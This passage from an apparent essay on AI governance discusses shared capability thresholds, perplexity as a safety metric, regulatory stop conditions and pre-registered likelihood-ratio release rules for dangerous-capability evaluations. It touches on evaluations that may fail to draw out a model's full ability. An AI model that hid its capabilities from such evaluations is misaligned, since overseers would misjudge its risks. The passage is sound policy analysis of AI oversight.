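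Thresholds that all companies share can also keep cautious companies from losing business to less cautious ones. OpenAI proposed at the end of November 2026 that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) describes this protection as one of the proposal's aims.

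A fixed threshold has to be set on some measurable quantity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested developers set common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. On OpenAI's own data, log perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki links values below 0.8 to transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more between 0.68 and 0.70.

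Perplexity avoids some problems of elicitation, because the developer does not have to get the model to perform a task. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, that developers use different data, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore be certain of a model's perplexity and still be unsure whether the model can do anything dangerous.

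Any fixed rule also implies a tolerance for risk, which may vary between models in ways that nobody chose. Suppose that a company releases every model whose logged result is "fail". This makes sense only if L is at most 11.4 for a model with a prior of 0.20, and at most 1.9 for a model with a prior of 0.60. In effect, the company treats a wrong release of the second model as one-sixth as serious. If it had to publish p and L, readers could see this and object.

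Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators stop development if a system had a "sufficiently high probability of being dangerous" or crossed a predefined red line. They would also stop high-risk development unless the assumptions behind the evaluation held "with very high probability". For existing models, these assumptions are that evaluators have considered the relevant routes to harm, chosen valid proxy tasks and drawn out the model's full ability.

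The release rule can give "very high" a numerical value. Suppose that a capable model always passes if all the assumptions hold and never passes otherwise, and that a model without the capability never passes. The likelihood ratio of a null result then equals the probability that at least one assumption fails. With prior odds of 1 to 4 and an L of 100, that probability can be at most 4 per cent. If it is divided equally among the three assumptions, each can have a probability of failure of little more than 1 per cent.

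Kaur's reporting template can keep most of the advantages of a fixed rule. Evaluators using it state the likelihood ratio they require, along with the L and the prior odds that determine it, and Kaur wants them to register their decision criteria before deployment decisions. In the running example, a company that had committed to a prior of 0.20 and an L of 20 would have needed a likelihood ratio of at most 0.2 to release the model. The "fail" gave 0.35, so the company would have had to hold the model back or gather more evidence. Anyone who later argued for a prior of 0.12 would have had to explain why they had not done so before the test.
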